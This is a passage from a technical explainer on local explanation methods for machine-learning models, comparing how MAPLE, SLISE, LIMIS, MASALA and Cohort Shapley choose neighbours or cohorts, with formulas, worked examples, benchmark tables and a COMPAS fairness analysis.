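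A global surrogate would suit a black-box model that was close to linear. MAPLE, whose neighbourhoods covered 12% of the data, had an error of 1.15, about a third lower than BELLA's 1.69. This suggests that the model is only roughly linear. A user who asks why the model made an unusual forecast for one row gets the same equation from BELLA as everyone else, and that equation may miss what made the row unusual. BELLA reports the size of the neighbourhood with each explanation, so a careful user can notice that the equation is not specific to that row.

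Wide neighbourhoods increased the error moderately in Wind and much more in Superconductivity, where the model predicts the temperature, in kelvins, below which a material loses its electrical resistance. Superconductivity was the largest table in the comparison, with 21,262 materials and 81 features. BELLA's neighbourhoods covered 53% of the training data, and its error was 14.24. MAPLE's covered 4.4%, and its error was 1.05. LIME's error was 23.17. If an equation typically misses the model's prediction by 14 kelvins, the user has little reason to trust its coefficients as an explanation of that prediction.

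BELLA was not short of rows, since it used about 10,000 and its minimum for 81 features is 162. Its explanations used 14 features on average against MAPLE's 81, which accounts for some of the extra error. BELLA's distance measure may also have contributed. It gives all 81 standardised features equal weight, so two materials that agree on the few properties the model depends on can still be far apart because they differ on the others. MAPLE's forest splits the data on features that help to predict the output, so irrelevant features have little influence on which rows count as near. Because the two methods differ in neighbourhood size, number of features and definition of nearness, the benchmark can't show how much each difference contributed to the thirteenfold gap.

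## Choosing neighbours by how the model behaves

A distance computed over every column includes differences in columns that the black-box model ignores. In the hospital's table, patient B closely matches A except in smoking and blood group, but those two differences put B further from A than C is. If the model uses neither column, its output for B is the same whether or not B smokes, and using C instead of B only makes the explanation worse.

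Each feature that the model ignores but the distance includes widens the neighbourhood needed to hold a given number of rows. Suppose 200 rows are spread evenly across five features, all running from 0 to 1, and the model uses only the first. A box around the target must span about 63% of every feature's range to hold 20 rows, since 0.63⁵ is about 0.1. A strip measured on the first feature alone would hold 20 rows while spanning only 10% of its range. A surrogate fitted in the box therefore averages the model's behaviour over 63% of the first feature's range instead of 10%.

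The model's outputs can guide the choice of neighbours instead. MAPLE, which appeared in the twelve-dataset comparison, uses these outputs to learn which features to compare rows on. SLISE collects the rows that a single linear model can describe, without comparing features.

### MAPLE: neighbours from a forest

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) describes MAPLE, a method for explaining a black-box model. MAPLE first trains a random forest to predict the model's outputs. Each tree divides the rows by a series of splits, such as systolic pressure above or below 155, into final groups called leaves. Training favours splits that separate high outputs from low ones, so the trees rarely split on a feature that the model ignores, unless it is closely related to one that the model uses. Rows in the same leaf are alike on the features used to reach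 it but can differ on everything else.

A training row earns weight each time it shares a leaf with the target. In a forest of $K$ trees, row $i$ receives the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\,:\,i \in L_k} \frac{1}{|L_k|},$$

where $L_k$ is the set of training rows in the target's leaf of tree $k$ and $|L_k|$ is the number of rows in it. The sum runs only over the trees in which row $i$ shares that leaf. Each tree therefore has the same total weight to give, and divides it equally among the rows in that leaf. Sharing a small leaf counts for more than sharing a large one.

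This example uses a forest of three trees and four training rows. Two of the rows are patients B and C from earlier. The others are patients D (age 70, blood pressure 150 over 95, model's output 0.36) and E (age 49, blood pressure 172 over 108, model's output 0.35).

| Tree | Patients in A's leaf | Training rows there | Share for each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systolic above 155 | B, E | 1/2 |
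| 2 | Age above 45 | B, D, E | 1/3 |
| 3 | Diastolic above 100 and age above 55 | B | 1 |

B's weight is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1)/3, or 0.61. E gets 0.28, D gets 0.11 and C gets 0. No tree splits on smoking, so B's smoking doesn't affect its weight.

A random forest predicts by averaging the outputs of the training rows with these same weights. For A, this average is 0.36, well below the model's 0.44, because an average can't exceed the highest output among the neighbours. A linear regression can exceed it by extending the slope beyond the neighbours. MAPLE therefore uses the weights in a linear regression, an idea Plumb and colleagues took from an earlier method called SILO.

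Before the regression, MAPLE drops some of the features. It looks only at the first split of each tree, at the root, and gives feature $j$ the score

$$s_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\text{tree } k \text{ splits on } j \text{ at its root}]\; r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the amount by which that split reduces the spread of the outputs within the groups. If the three root splits reduced it by 0.012 for systolic pressure, 0.009 for diastolic pressure and 0.005 for age, the two pressures would rank highest. MAPLE keeps the $d$ features with the highest scores. To choose $d$, it tries every value from one to the full number of features and takes the one that predicts best on held-out rows. The coefficients of the explanation are then

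$$\hat\beta_x = (Z^\top W_x Z)^{-1} Z^\top W_x\, y,$$

where $Z$ holds the selected columns and a column of ones for the intercept, $W_x$ has the weights on its diagonal, and $y$ holds the black-box model's outputs.

MAPLE chooses neighbours separately for each target but uses the same list of features for everyone. A feature that matters only to a small group, such as a kidney measurement that the model uses only for dialysis patients, will hardly ever give the best split of the whole table. MAPLE may then leave it out of those patients' explanations even though the trees use it lower down to choose their neighbours. Plumb and colleagues suggest scoring features along the target's own paths through the trees, but leave this for future work.

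### Sharp jumps in the model's output

Plumb and colleagues examined the neighbourhoods on small invented data sets of 200 rows and five features, where the output depended only on the first feature. They trained a forest as the model to explain, moved the target along the first feature in steps of 0.1, and looked up the 20 training rows with the most weight at each step. On the four irrelevant features, these rows were as spread out as the whole data set, unlike neighbours chosen by plain distance. On the relevant feature, the neighbourhood was narrow where the output changed steeply and wide where it was flat.

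The method worked poorly when the output jumped at a threshold. Nearly all the trees split close to the threshold, so the influential rows were on the same side as the target, and the neighbourhood changed abruptly when the target crossed it. Suppose the hospital's model adds 0.2 to the predicted risk once systolic pressure passes 160. A patient at 163 gets neighbours who are all above 160, and among them systolic pressure makes no difference to the prediction. The surrogate's coefficient for pressure is therefore about zero, although a pressure four points lower would cut the patient's predicted risk by 0.2. A distance-based neighbourhood would include patients on both sides and produce a slope, but that slope would not describe the flat parts or the jump.

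A zero coefficient from MAPLE can therefore mean that the feature is either irrelevant or decisive. Plumb and colleagues propose plotting the feature's values among the influential rows. If the target's value is near one end, as 163 would be in a neighbourhood running from 160 to 190, a jump is probably nearby. If it is near the middle, one can vary it across the feature's range and see whether the neighbourhood shifts smoothly or abruptly. The plots take little computation because they need only the forest's weights. But Plumb and colleagues demonstrated them only on the invented data, with one relevant feature, and jumps that depend on several features would be harder to see.

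### MAPLE against LIME

A surrogate can match the model perfectly at the target and still explain nothing. A flat one that always returns 0.44 is exactly right for patient A. Plumb and colleagues therefore scored explanations at points around each target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\,\sigma)}\bigl[(g_x(x') - f(x'))^2\bigr],$$

where $g_x$ is the surrogate fitted for target $x$ and $x'$ is a copy of the target with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every feature. They scaled all the variables, including the outcome, to a standard deviation of 1, drew five noisy copies per target, and reported the square root of the average. The black-box model was a support vector regression, which fits a smooth curved surface to the data. These are the errors with $\sigma = 0.1$, averaged over 25 runs:

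| Data set | Rows | Features | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 392 | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 |
| Happiness | 578 | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Housing | 506 | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 |
| Winequality-red | 1,599 | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 |
| Day | 731 | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Music | 1,059 | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| Communities | 1,993 | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Crimes | 2,214 | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 |

MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on every data set except Crimes, where the difference was not statistically significant. Its error was 30% to 47% lower on data sets with 15 features or fewer. The gap was smaller on Music (7%) and Communities (4%), which have 70 or more features.

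With $\sigma = 0.25$, MAPLE was still significantly better on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and Winequality-red. LIME was significantly better on Communities, Crimes and Music, the three data sets with the most features.

Plumb and colleagues consider $\sigma = 0.25$ unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions, because small changes to 103 features add up to a large one. With 103 features, the noisy copies lie about 2.5 from the target ($0.25\sqrt{103}$). But two randomly chosen rows of the same table are typically about 14 apart ($\sqrt{2 \times 103}$), so the copies are still close to the target compared with a typical real row. An explanation that fails at that distance will probably fail for most real neighbours too, unless the failure depends on the direction of the noise.

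The noise may well have favoured LIME. It changes every feature independently, so the noisy copies ignore the correlations in the data and tend to lie off the manifold. LIME's surrogate is trained on similar points, while MAPLE's is trained only on real rows, which contain little information about directions in which the data don't vary. The other likely cause of LIME's advantage is a shortage of real rows. Plumb and colleagues used half of each table for training, which left about 1,000 rows for Communities, and the forest's weights concentrate MAPLE's regression on a fraction of those. LIME can generate as many points as it needs to estimate 103 slopes. The experiment can't separate the two causes, and a test on held-out real rows near each target would have helped.

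An independent evaluation was less favourable to MAPLE. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built models that are sums of separate parts, each using one feature or a small group of features, so the true contribution of each part to a prediction is known exactly. They compared these true contributions with the explanations by cosine distance, where 0 means the two lists of contributions point in the same direction and 1 means they are unrelated. Over seven combinations of data set and model, MAPLE's distance ranged from 0.27 to 0.96, and LIME came closer to the truth in six of the seven. SHAP's distance was never above 0.05.

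SHAP's near-perfect score is due in large part to the design of the test. When a model is a sum of parts, filling gaps with values from other rows recovers each part's contribution relative to its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer then add the true average back. For LIME and MAPLE, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, which gives the wrong contribution for curves even when the surrogate is right. If one part of the model is $x^2$ and the target has $x = 3$, the true contribution is 9, but the exact slope there is 6, so their calculation gives 18. The difference is in the surrogate's intercept. This problem affects both LIME and MAPLE, so it doesn't explain why MAPLE sometimes scores worse than LIME.

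The evaluation also included 2,000 synthetic formulas, on which every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. High fidelity to the model's outputs is only weak evidence that a surrogate's feature contributions are correct. The rank correlation between fidelity and correctness was 0.8 or higher in four of the seven combinations but only 0.2 to 0.41 in the other three.

### SLISE: the largest set of rows that one surrogate fits

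MAPLE chooses neighbours with a forest before it fits the surrogate, so a linear model may not suit the rows it has chosen. SLISE, by Björklund and colleagues, chooses the neighbours and fits the surrogate together. It searches for the linear model that passes exactly through the target and matches the black-box model, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, on as many real rows as possible, and it takes those rows as the neighbourhood.

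To force the surrogate through the target, SLISE subtracts the target's feature values and output from every row. The target then sits at zero, and any linear model without an intercept passes through it. If the black-box model outputs probabilities, SLISE first converts them to log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which have no upper or lower limit. With $r_i = y_i - \alpha^\top x_i$ as the error on row $i$, it looks for the coefficients $\alpha$ that minimise

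$$\sum_{i:\; r_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{r_i^2}{n} - \varepsilon^2\right) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\alpha_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \alpha_j^2 .$$

The terms with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ keep the coefficients few and small. In the main sum, each row within the tolerance lowers the total by almost $\varepsilon^2$, and rows outside it have no effect, however badly the surrogate fits them. Dividing $r_i^2$ by the number of rows $n$ makes the size of the set matter more than the closeness of the fit. With 100 rows and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a surrogate that fits 40 rows perfectly scores −0.400, while one that fits 41 rows with every error at the limit scores −0.406, which is better because the total is being minimised.

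Finding the best set exactly is not feasible for tables of any size (the problem is NP-hard), because a small change in the coefficients can move rows in or out of the set and the loss jumps each time. SLISE begins with a blurred version of the loss in which row $i$ counts with weight

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\varepsilon^2 - r_i^2)}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ every row has a weight of one half, and the problem is convex, so it is easy to solve. SLISE then raises $\beta$ in steps and starts each search from the previous solution. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a row with an error of 0.05 and another with an error of 0.3 have weights of 0.54 and 0.17 at $\beta = 20$. At $\beta = 1{,}000$ their weights are practically 1 and 0, as in the original loss. The size of each step depends on how much the solution could deteriorate, which gives some guarantee of quality but doesn't ensure that SLISE finds the largest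 set.

SLISE never measures how far a row is from the target. Björklund and colleagues left distance out because a good distance measure is hard to define, but they mention distance-based weights as a possible extension. The surrogate for patient A in the first section gives patient C a risk of −0.07, while the model gives 0.03, so the error is just under 0.1. If SLISE worked directly on these probabilities with a tolerance of 0.1, it would include C in A's neighbourhood, even though C is 27 years younger and has normal blood pressure. It would leave out a patient much like A if the model treated that patient differently. The neighbourhood can therefore omit rows close to the target where the surrogate is wrong.

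SLISE returns the list of rows in the set, so the user can at least check whether it includes the rows nearest to the target. If most of them are missing, the surrogate describes a trend that the target happens to lie on and gives little information about how the model behaves around the target.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a smaller set, but not necessarily a closer one. Björklund and colleagues recommend choosing $\varepsilon$ based on how much error is acceptable. In their experiments, they tried values from 0.1 to 1 and kept the one for which a global fit covered nearly half of the data. An explanation tuned this way is about as broad as DLIME's clusters were on the medical data.

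### SLISE against LIME and SHAP

Björklund and colleagues compared the methods on cars, film reviews, handwritten characters and particle jets. They measured local accuracy as the average error at the target itself. SLISE and SHAP had zero error because both match the target's prediction by construction, while LIME's average error ranged from 0.06 to 0.30. On the car data, both versions of LIME had a larger average error at the target than a single linear model fitted to the whole table.

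Coverage was the share of all rows on which a target's surrogate came within 0.1 of the black-box model. This is stricter than the coverage in the BELLA benchmark, which counted rows without checking the error. Stability was the surrogate's average error on the target's nearest neighbour, so lower is better. Where the comparison included several versions of LIME or SHAP, the table gives the best result.

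| Data set | Measure | SLISE | SHAP | LIME | One global linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCARS (cars) | Coverage | 0.347 | 0.166 | 0.336 | 0.344 |
| | Stability | 0.137 | 0.176 | 0.306 | 0.157 |
| JETS (table) | Coverage | 0.743 | 0.274 | 0.411 | 0.739 |
| | Stability | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| IMDB (reviews) | Coverage | 0.325 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.282 |
| | Stability | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.248 | 0.198 |
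| EMNIST (digits) | Coverage | 0.700 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.379 |
| | Stability | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.560 |
| JET IMAGES | Coverage | 0.399 | 0.276 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| | Stability | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.306 |

SLISE has the best coverage on every data set, as expected, because it maximises something very similar. The last column is more informative. On the two ordinary tables, MTCARS and JETS, a single global linear model covers as many rows as SLISE's separate explanations, to within half a percentage point. SLISE's advantage there is that it matches the target exactly and has a smaller error on the target's nearest neighbour. On the two image data sets, it clearly beats the global model on both measures. The good stability scores also reduce the concern about distant rows, since on average the surrogate held for the row closest to the target.

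The jet data give the strongest reason to use real rows, because an invented jet could violate conservation of energy. A neural network rated one jet 84% likely to come from a quark. In SLISE's explanation, each feature contributes its normalised value times its coefficient. The jet's girth was below average (−1.209) and had a negative coefficient (−0.604), so it added 0.73 towards "quark". A second measure of width added 0.55, and high momentum across the beam added 0.36. This agrees with the physics, because gluons tend to radiate more than quarks and so produce wider jets with more particles.

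The same jets can be drawn as images in which each pixel shows how much energy passed through it. Because grey stands for energy, LIME adds particles when it greys out a patch in an empty area. Björklund and colleagues also changed the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and recorded how far the prediction moved. Only SLISE consistently picked out the right pixels in the jet images, and it did about as well as the other methods elsewhere, although this test, like LIME, relies on altered inputs.

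Agreement with physics is welcome, but it partly reflects the jet data rather than the network, because a surrogate fitted to real rows can give weight to features that the network ignores. The example also shows the problem with ignoring distance. The jet's momentum was 6.6 normalised units above the centre of the data, so few real jets can have been near it, and the coefficient for momentum probably comes mostly from far more ordinary jets.

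SLISE was less reliable when it had few rows for each feature. Björklund and colleagues ran every method repeatedly on the same targets and compared how the coefficients ranked from run to run, with 1 meaning an identical ranking. SLISE scored 0.999 on the jet table and 0.997 on the jet images, but 0.82 on MTCARS and 0.66 on EMNIST. On MTCARS, SHAP and LIME both scored above 0.93. On EMNIST, SHAP scored at most 0.41, while LIME scored up to 0.96, partly because it groups pixels into patches that share a rank. Björklund and colleagues attribute SLISE's low scores to the small number of rows relative to features, since more rows smooth out the loss and leave fewer places for the search to get stuck.

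MTCARS has 32 cars and ten features. A linear model with ten free coefficients can pass exactly through the target and almost any ten other cars, whatever the black-box model predicts. If the set holds about half of the cars, this flexibility alone could explain most of its members. Penalising the coefficients reduces the flexibility but doesn't remove it, and several very different surrogates can have sets of nearly the same size. For a small table, it is worth running SLISE several times and distrusting any coefficient that changes sign.

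### Learned weights and linear regions

Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019), in *RL-LIM*, object that MAPLE's forest is trained without regard to how well the final surrogate will fit. Their method, renamed LIMIS in a later version, trains a neural network to choose the rows. The network takes a target, a training row and the black-box model's output for that row, and returns the probability of using the row. During training, the method samples rows with these probabilities, fits a surrogate to them, and adjusts the network by reinforcement learning so that choices leading to a smaller error at the target become more likely. A penalty on the number of selected rows keeps the neighbourhood small. In *LIMIS*, the surrogates matched the black-box model better than those of LIME, SILO and MAPLE in 19 of 20 combinations of data set and model, though often only slightly better than the best rival. On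 a data set of Facebook comments, however, MAPLE's surrogates did worse than always predicting the average for three of the four black-box models, while LIMIS's beat that baseline for all four. Because the training reward depends only on the error at the target, a flat surrogate could in principle earn it, as Plumb and colleagues warned, but errors at nearby points were at most about 7% higher than at the target. LIMIS also needs a lot of data. In tests on synthetic data with known coefficients, the average error of the recovered coefficients halved between the smallest and the largest training set, and simpler ways of training the network worked better on the smallest. The network that picks the rows is also a black box, so a user can see which patients it chose for A but not why.

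MASALA chooses neighbours without a second black box. Anwar and colleagues plot the model's predictions against one feature at a time and divide each plot into stretches where the trend is roughly a straight line, merging any stretch that contains too few points with a neighbouring one. The target's neighbours are the rows that fall in the same stretch as the target on every feature, and an ordinary linear regression on them gives the explanation. Once the stretches are fixed, no step is random, so repeated explanations are identical. They compared MASALA with LIME and with CHILLI, a version of LIME whose invented inputs follow the training data more closely, on 20 targets from each of two data sets. For a model of the remaining life of aircraft engines, MASALA's average error at the target was 35.9, against 60.5 for the best setting of CHILLI and 67.0 for the best setting of LIME. For a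 model of air temperature at Heathrow, its error was 0.50, while LIME and CHILLI with very narrow neighbourhoods had errors of practically zero. Narrow neighbourhoods tend to give low errors at the target, but LIME's explanations at that setting varied a great deal from run to run. A more basic weakness of MASALA is that it checks for sparse stretches on each feature separately. The engine data have 24 features, and cutting each of them once creates almost 17 million possible combinations of stretches for about 34,000 training rows. Correlated features keep most rows within far fewer combinations, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that an unusual engine will share its combination with enough others to fit a regression.

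## Explaining by averages over similar cases

Mase and colleagues propose Cohort Shapley to avoid impossible data. The method averages the black-box model's outputs over groups of real rows that resemble the target, and measures how the average changes as the groups narrow. It fits no surrogate, so it has no coefficients to estimate.

For patient A, a doctor could start with the average predicted risk of all the hospital's patients, then keep only those of about A's age, and then only those who also have about A's systolic pressure. If the average barely changes at the first step and jumps at the second, blood pressure seems to account for most of A's high risk. The order matters because older patients tend to have higher pressure, so narrowing by age first captures part of the effect of pressure. Cohort Shapley therefore averages the results over every order.

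### From similarity to credit

The user decides, one feature at a time, which values count as similar to the target's. For a yes-or-no feature, similar usually means equal. For a number, it can mean within a fixed tolerance, within some percentage of the target's value, or in the same band (ages 60 to 69, for example). Comparing features separately avoids the scaling problems of distance measures, which have to combine differences in units such as years and millimetres of mercury, but every numerical feature needs its own tolerance.

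The cohort for a set of features $u$ contains the rows that are similar to the target $t$ on every feature in $u$, whatever their values on the others:

$$C_t(u) = \{\, i : x_{ij} \text{ is similar to } x_{tj} \text{ for every } j \in u \,\}.$$

With no features in $u$, the cohort is the whole table. The target is similar to itself, so no cohort is ever empty. The value of $u$ is the cohort's average output,

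$$\nu(u) = \frac{\text{sum of the model's outputs in } C_t(u)}{\text{number of rows in } C_t(u)},$$

and this average takes the place of $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula that SHAP uses. The resulting credits add up to the average of the narrowest cohort minus the average of the whole table.

The method needs only one stored number per row, so it can explain the predictions of a model that nobody outside a company can run. It can also explain other numbers, such as the model's error on each person.

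### The eight-row example

Mase and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three yes-or-no features and the model $f = x_1 - 2x_2$, which does not depend on $x_3$. Each of the eight feature combinations occurs once, and the target is row 1.

| Row | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
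| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Three features have eight subsets, so there are eight cohorts. The last column gives the averages when row 7 cannot occur.

| Features matched | Rows in the cohort | Average | Average without row 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 8 | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| $x_1$ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
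| $x_3$ | 1, 3, 5, 7 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1, 3 | −1 | −1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1, 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With all eight rows, the target's output of 0 is 1/2 above average, and the credits have to account for that half. Of the six possible orders, $x_1$ comes first in two, last in two, and in the middle once after $x_2$ and once after $x_3$. Its credit is

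$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{6}\Bigl(2\bigl[-1 + \tfrac12\bigr] + 2\bigl[0 - \tfrac12\bigr] + \bigl[0 - \tfrac12\bigr] + \bigl[-1 + \tfrac12\bigr]\Bigr) = -\tfrac12 .$$

Matching on $x_2$ raises the average by exactly 1 in every order, so $\phi_2 = 1$. Matching on $x_3$ never changes the average, so $\phi_3 = 0$. These credits describe the model well, since having $x_1 = 0$ lowers the target by half a unit, having $x_2 = 0$ raises it by one unit, and $x_3$ has no effect.

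Now suppose that the combination $(1, 1, 0)$ is impossible, and delete row 7. The same arithmetic gives

$$\phi_1 = -\tfrac{139}{252}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{239}{252}, \qquad \phi_3 = \tfrac{8}{252},$$

or about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The model hasn't changed, but $x_3$ now gets credit. All of it comes from the two orders in which $x_3$ goes first, where the average rises from −3/7 to −1/3. In the remaining table, $x_2$ equals 1 in three rows out of seven, but in only one of the three rows where $x_3 = 0$. Knowing that $x_3 = 0$ makes $x_2 = 1$ less likely, and $x_2 = 1$ lowers the output.

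The earlier model $f = x_1x_2(1 - x_3)$ outputs 0 in all seven remaining rows, so cohort Shapley gives every feature a credit of 0, unlike SHAP.

### Credit for a feature the model does not use

If a bank's model ignores a feature, changing that feature can't help a rejected applicant, and Mase and colleagues agree that suggesting it would be bad advice. Credit based on association can also have the wrong sign for a feature the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example $f = 100x + y$ with three equally common rows: $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. They compute Shapley values from averages over the rows that match the target exactly, which is what cohort Shapley does when similar means equal. The credit for $y$ is about +16 for the target $(1,0)$ and −8 for the target $(1,1)$. A reader would conclude that raising $y$ lowers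 the output, but raising $y$ increases it. The credit is negative because $y = 1$ sometimes comes with $x = 0$, which lowers the output by 100.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found that unused features got credit in real data. A linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients, used only three of ten features, but the other seven got non-zero credits too. They warn that this could mislead a fairness analysis, because an auditor might conclude that a model is sensitive to a feature it doesn't use.

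Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, show how such credit arises in the Boston housing data. Their model hardly used the share of land zoned for large lots, if at all. For one district, a version of SHAP that fills gaps with average values gave this feature zero credit, while cohort Shapley ranked it among the top three. Districts with many large lots rarely have a large lower-status population, and the model did rely on the size of that population. The crime rate was the most important feature under SHAP but one of the least important under cohort Shapley. Mase and colleagues trace its high SHAP rank to a mixed row far from any real district, for which the model predicted a price of about 14, against 28 for the district itself.

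They also point out that matching on the crime rate removed far fewer districts than matching on the number of rooms did. The credit that cohort Shapley gives a feature therefore depends partly on how unusual the target's value for that feature is. If most rows resemble the target on a feature, matching on it can hardly change the average, even if the model relies on that feature.

The purpose of a fairness analysis can be to measure credit for features the model doesn't use. A lender can leave race out of its model and still treat racial groups differently by relying on postcodes, a practice known as redlining. Any method that explains a prediction by changing the model's inputs must give zero credit to race when race isn't an input, so such a model would appear not to discriminate by race. Cohort Shapley can include race if the data includes each person's race.

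The disagreement is mostly about what the credit means. Cohort Shapley measures how much knowing a person's race changes their expected prediction, not how the prediction would change if the model received a different race. This is useful for finding disparities, but it can't show whether a disparity comes from a deliberate proxy or from a feature with a legitimate use. Mase and colleagues therefore say that a large credit for a protected feature doesn't prove redlining. A small credit doesn't rule out redlining, because if the table also contains a feature that closely tracks race, the two share the credit and race looks less important than it is.

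### The COMPAS study

*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) applies the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Its developer keeps the algorithm secret, and race is not among the inputs. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica published ratings and later arrests for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and argued that the tool was biased against Black people. Other researchers disputed this, partly because common definitions of fairness conflict when two groups reoffend at different rates.

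Mase and colleagues used the 5,278 defendants who were Black or White. They described each by race, gender, age in three bands, prior arrests in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. They counted a defendant as predicted to reoffend if rated in the top six of ten risk groups, and as reoffending if arrested for another crime within two years. "Similar" meant equal on all five features. The table shows the average credit race received when they explained different quantities. Each quantity is coded as 1 or 0, except the error, which can also be −1.

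| Quantity explained | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| Did reoffend | +0.032 | −0.048 |
| Error (outcome minus prediction) | −0.035 | +0.054 |
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend | +0.022 | −0.033 |
| Wrongly predicted not to reoffend | −0.014 | +0.021 |

Race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White one. Its average effect on the predictions was about twice its effect on actual reoffending. The average prediction for Black defendants was 0.098 above the overall average. The five credits add up to this difference, with race accounting for about two-thirds of it, prior arrests for 0.016 and age for 0.012.

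The individual credits also showed differences within each group. The average effect of race on the prediction was −0.112 for White men, −0.065 for White women, +0.072 for Black men and +0.045 for Black women. For women, who reoffended less often than the tool predicted, gender affected the error more than race did, with an average credit of −0.083.

Mase and colleagues used the Bayesian bootstrap to judge how much these figures depend on who happened to be in the data. It gives every defendant a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1, recomputes all the cohort averages with those weights, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of the results indicates the sampling uncertainty. The method also works for a single person's explanation because it never removes anyone completely, whereas an ordinary bootstrap draws rows with replacement and could leave the target out of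 its own cohort.

The average credit for race on the error stayed clearly negative for Black defendants and clearly positive for White ones, including when the researchers split each group by gender. In the 2023 paper, Mase and colleagues also bootstrapped the explanation for one defendant and found it more uncertain than the group averages. They had picked this defendant because of an extreme credit, and they note that the analysis doesn't correct for this selection.

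The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when cohorts are very small. If the target is the only row in a cohort, the weighted average equals the target's own output whatever its weight, so the bootstrap shows no variation, even though adding one similar person could change the average considerably. This was a minor concern for COMPAS, because its five features have so few values that only 120 combinations are possible, with an average of 44 defendants per combination.

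The bootstrap also does not account for the choice of features and bands. The middle age band runs from 25 to 45, so the method treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If Black defendants within a band are younger on average, the method can attribute an effect of age to race. This matters because Mase and colleagues report that another study found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. COMPAS also used more features than the public data contain. Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, and say that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects.

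### How the tolerance changes the answer

The five patients from the earlier examples can show the effect of the tolerance. Their average risk is 0.31. The target is patient A, whose risk is 0.44, and the only features are age and systolic pressure. Pressures within 5 points of each other count as similar throughout, so A's cohort on pressure is A and E.

| | Ages within 5 years | Ages within 15 years |
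|---|---|---|
| Cohort on age | A, B | A, B, D, E |
| Cohort on both features | A | A, E |
| Credit for age | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| Credit for systolic pressure | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Total explained | 0.130 | 0.085 |

Widening the tolerance for age halves the credit for age and makes blood pressure the more important feature. The credit for blood pressure also changes, although its tolerance stayed the same. With the wider tolerance, the credits explain the average risk of A and E, which is 0.395, instead of A's own risk of 0.44.

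If the tolerance is so wide that every row counts as similar, every cohort is the whole table and every feature gets zero credit. At the other extreme, only equal values count as similar, and no other row shares any of the target's values. Matching on any one feature then leaves only the target, so the first feature matched gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the rest get nothing. Each feature goes first equally often, so they all get equal credit, whatever the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports the same failure in an experiment where a feature unrelated to the model got as much credit as the two that mattered.

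Realistic tolerances lie between these extremes, but nobody has a rule for choosing them. Sundararajan and Najmi tried 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on the diabetes data and got different credits, with no way to tell which were better. Mase and colleagues cite research on related problems that found little benefit from using more than three, five or ten bands. Those studies measured how well bands preserve an average or a slope, and a model with sharp thresholds may need finer bands.

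The form of the rule also affects which patients count as similar. With bands of ten points, A's pressure of 168 is similar to 160 but not to 170. A tolerance centred on the target avoids such edges, but a percentage tolerance can make one patient similar to another without the reverse being true. At 10%, a patient with a pressure of 152 is similar to A, whose range starts at 151.2, but A is not similar to that patient, whose range ends at 167.2. Bands make similarity mutual, so it is easier to explain to two people why the method compared them.

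When a table has many features, the cohort that matches the target on all of them very often contains only the target. This is harmless at the last step, because the average then equals the prediction being explained. The cohorts just before it are a problem because they may contain only two or three people. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that such averages can be poorly determined, but consider them much better determined than a model's output for an extreme or impossible input. This is plausible for inputs like a price of minus $1 million, but less convincing for a mixed row that is only slightly unusual, where a smooth model may be more reliable than an average over two people.

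### Estimating the missing averages

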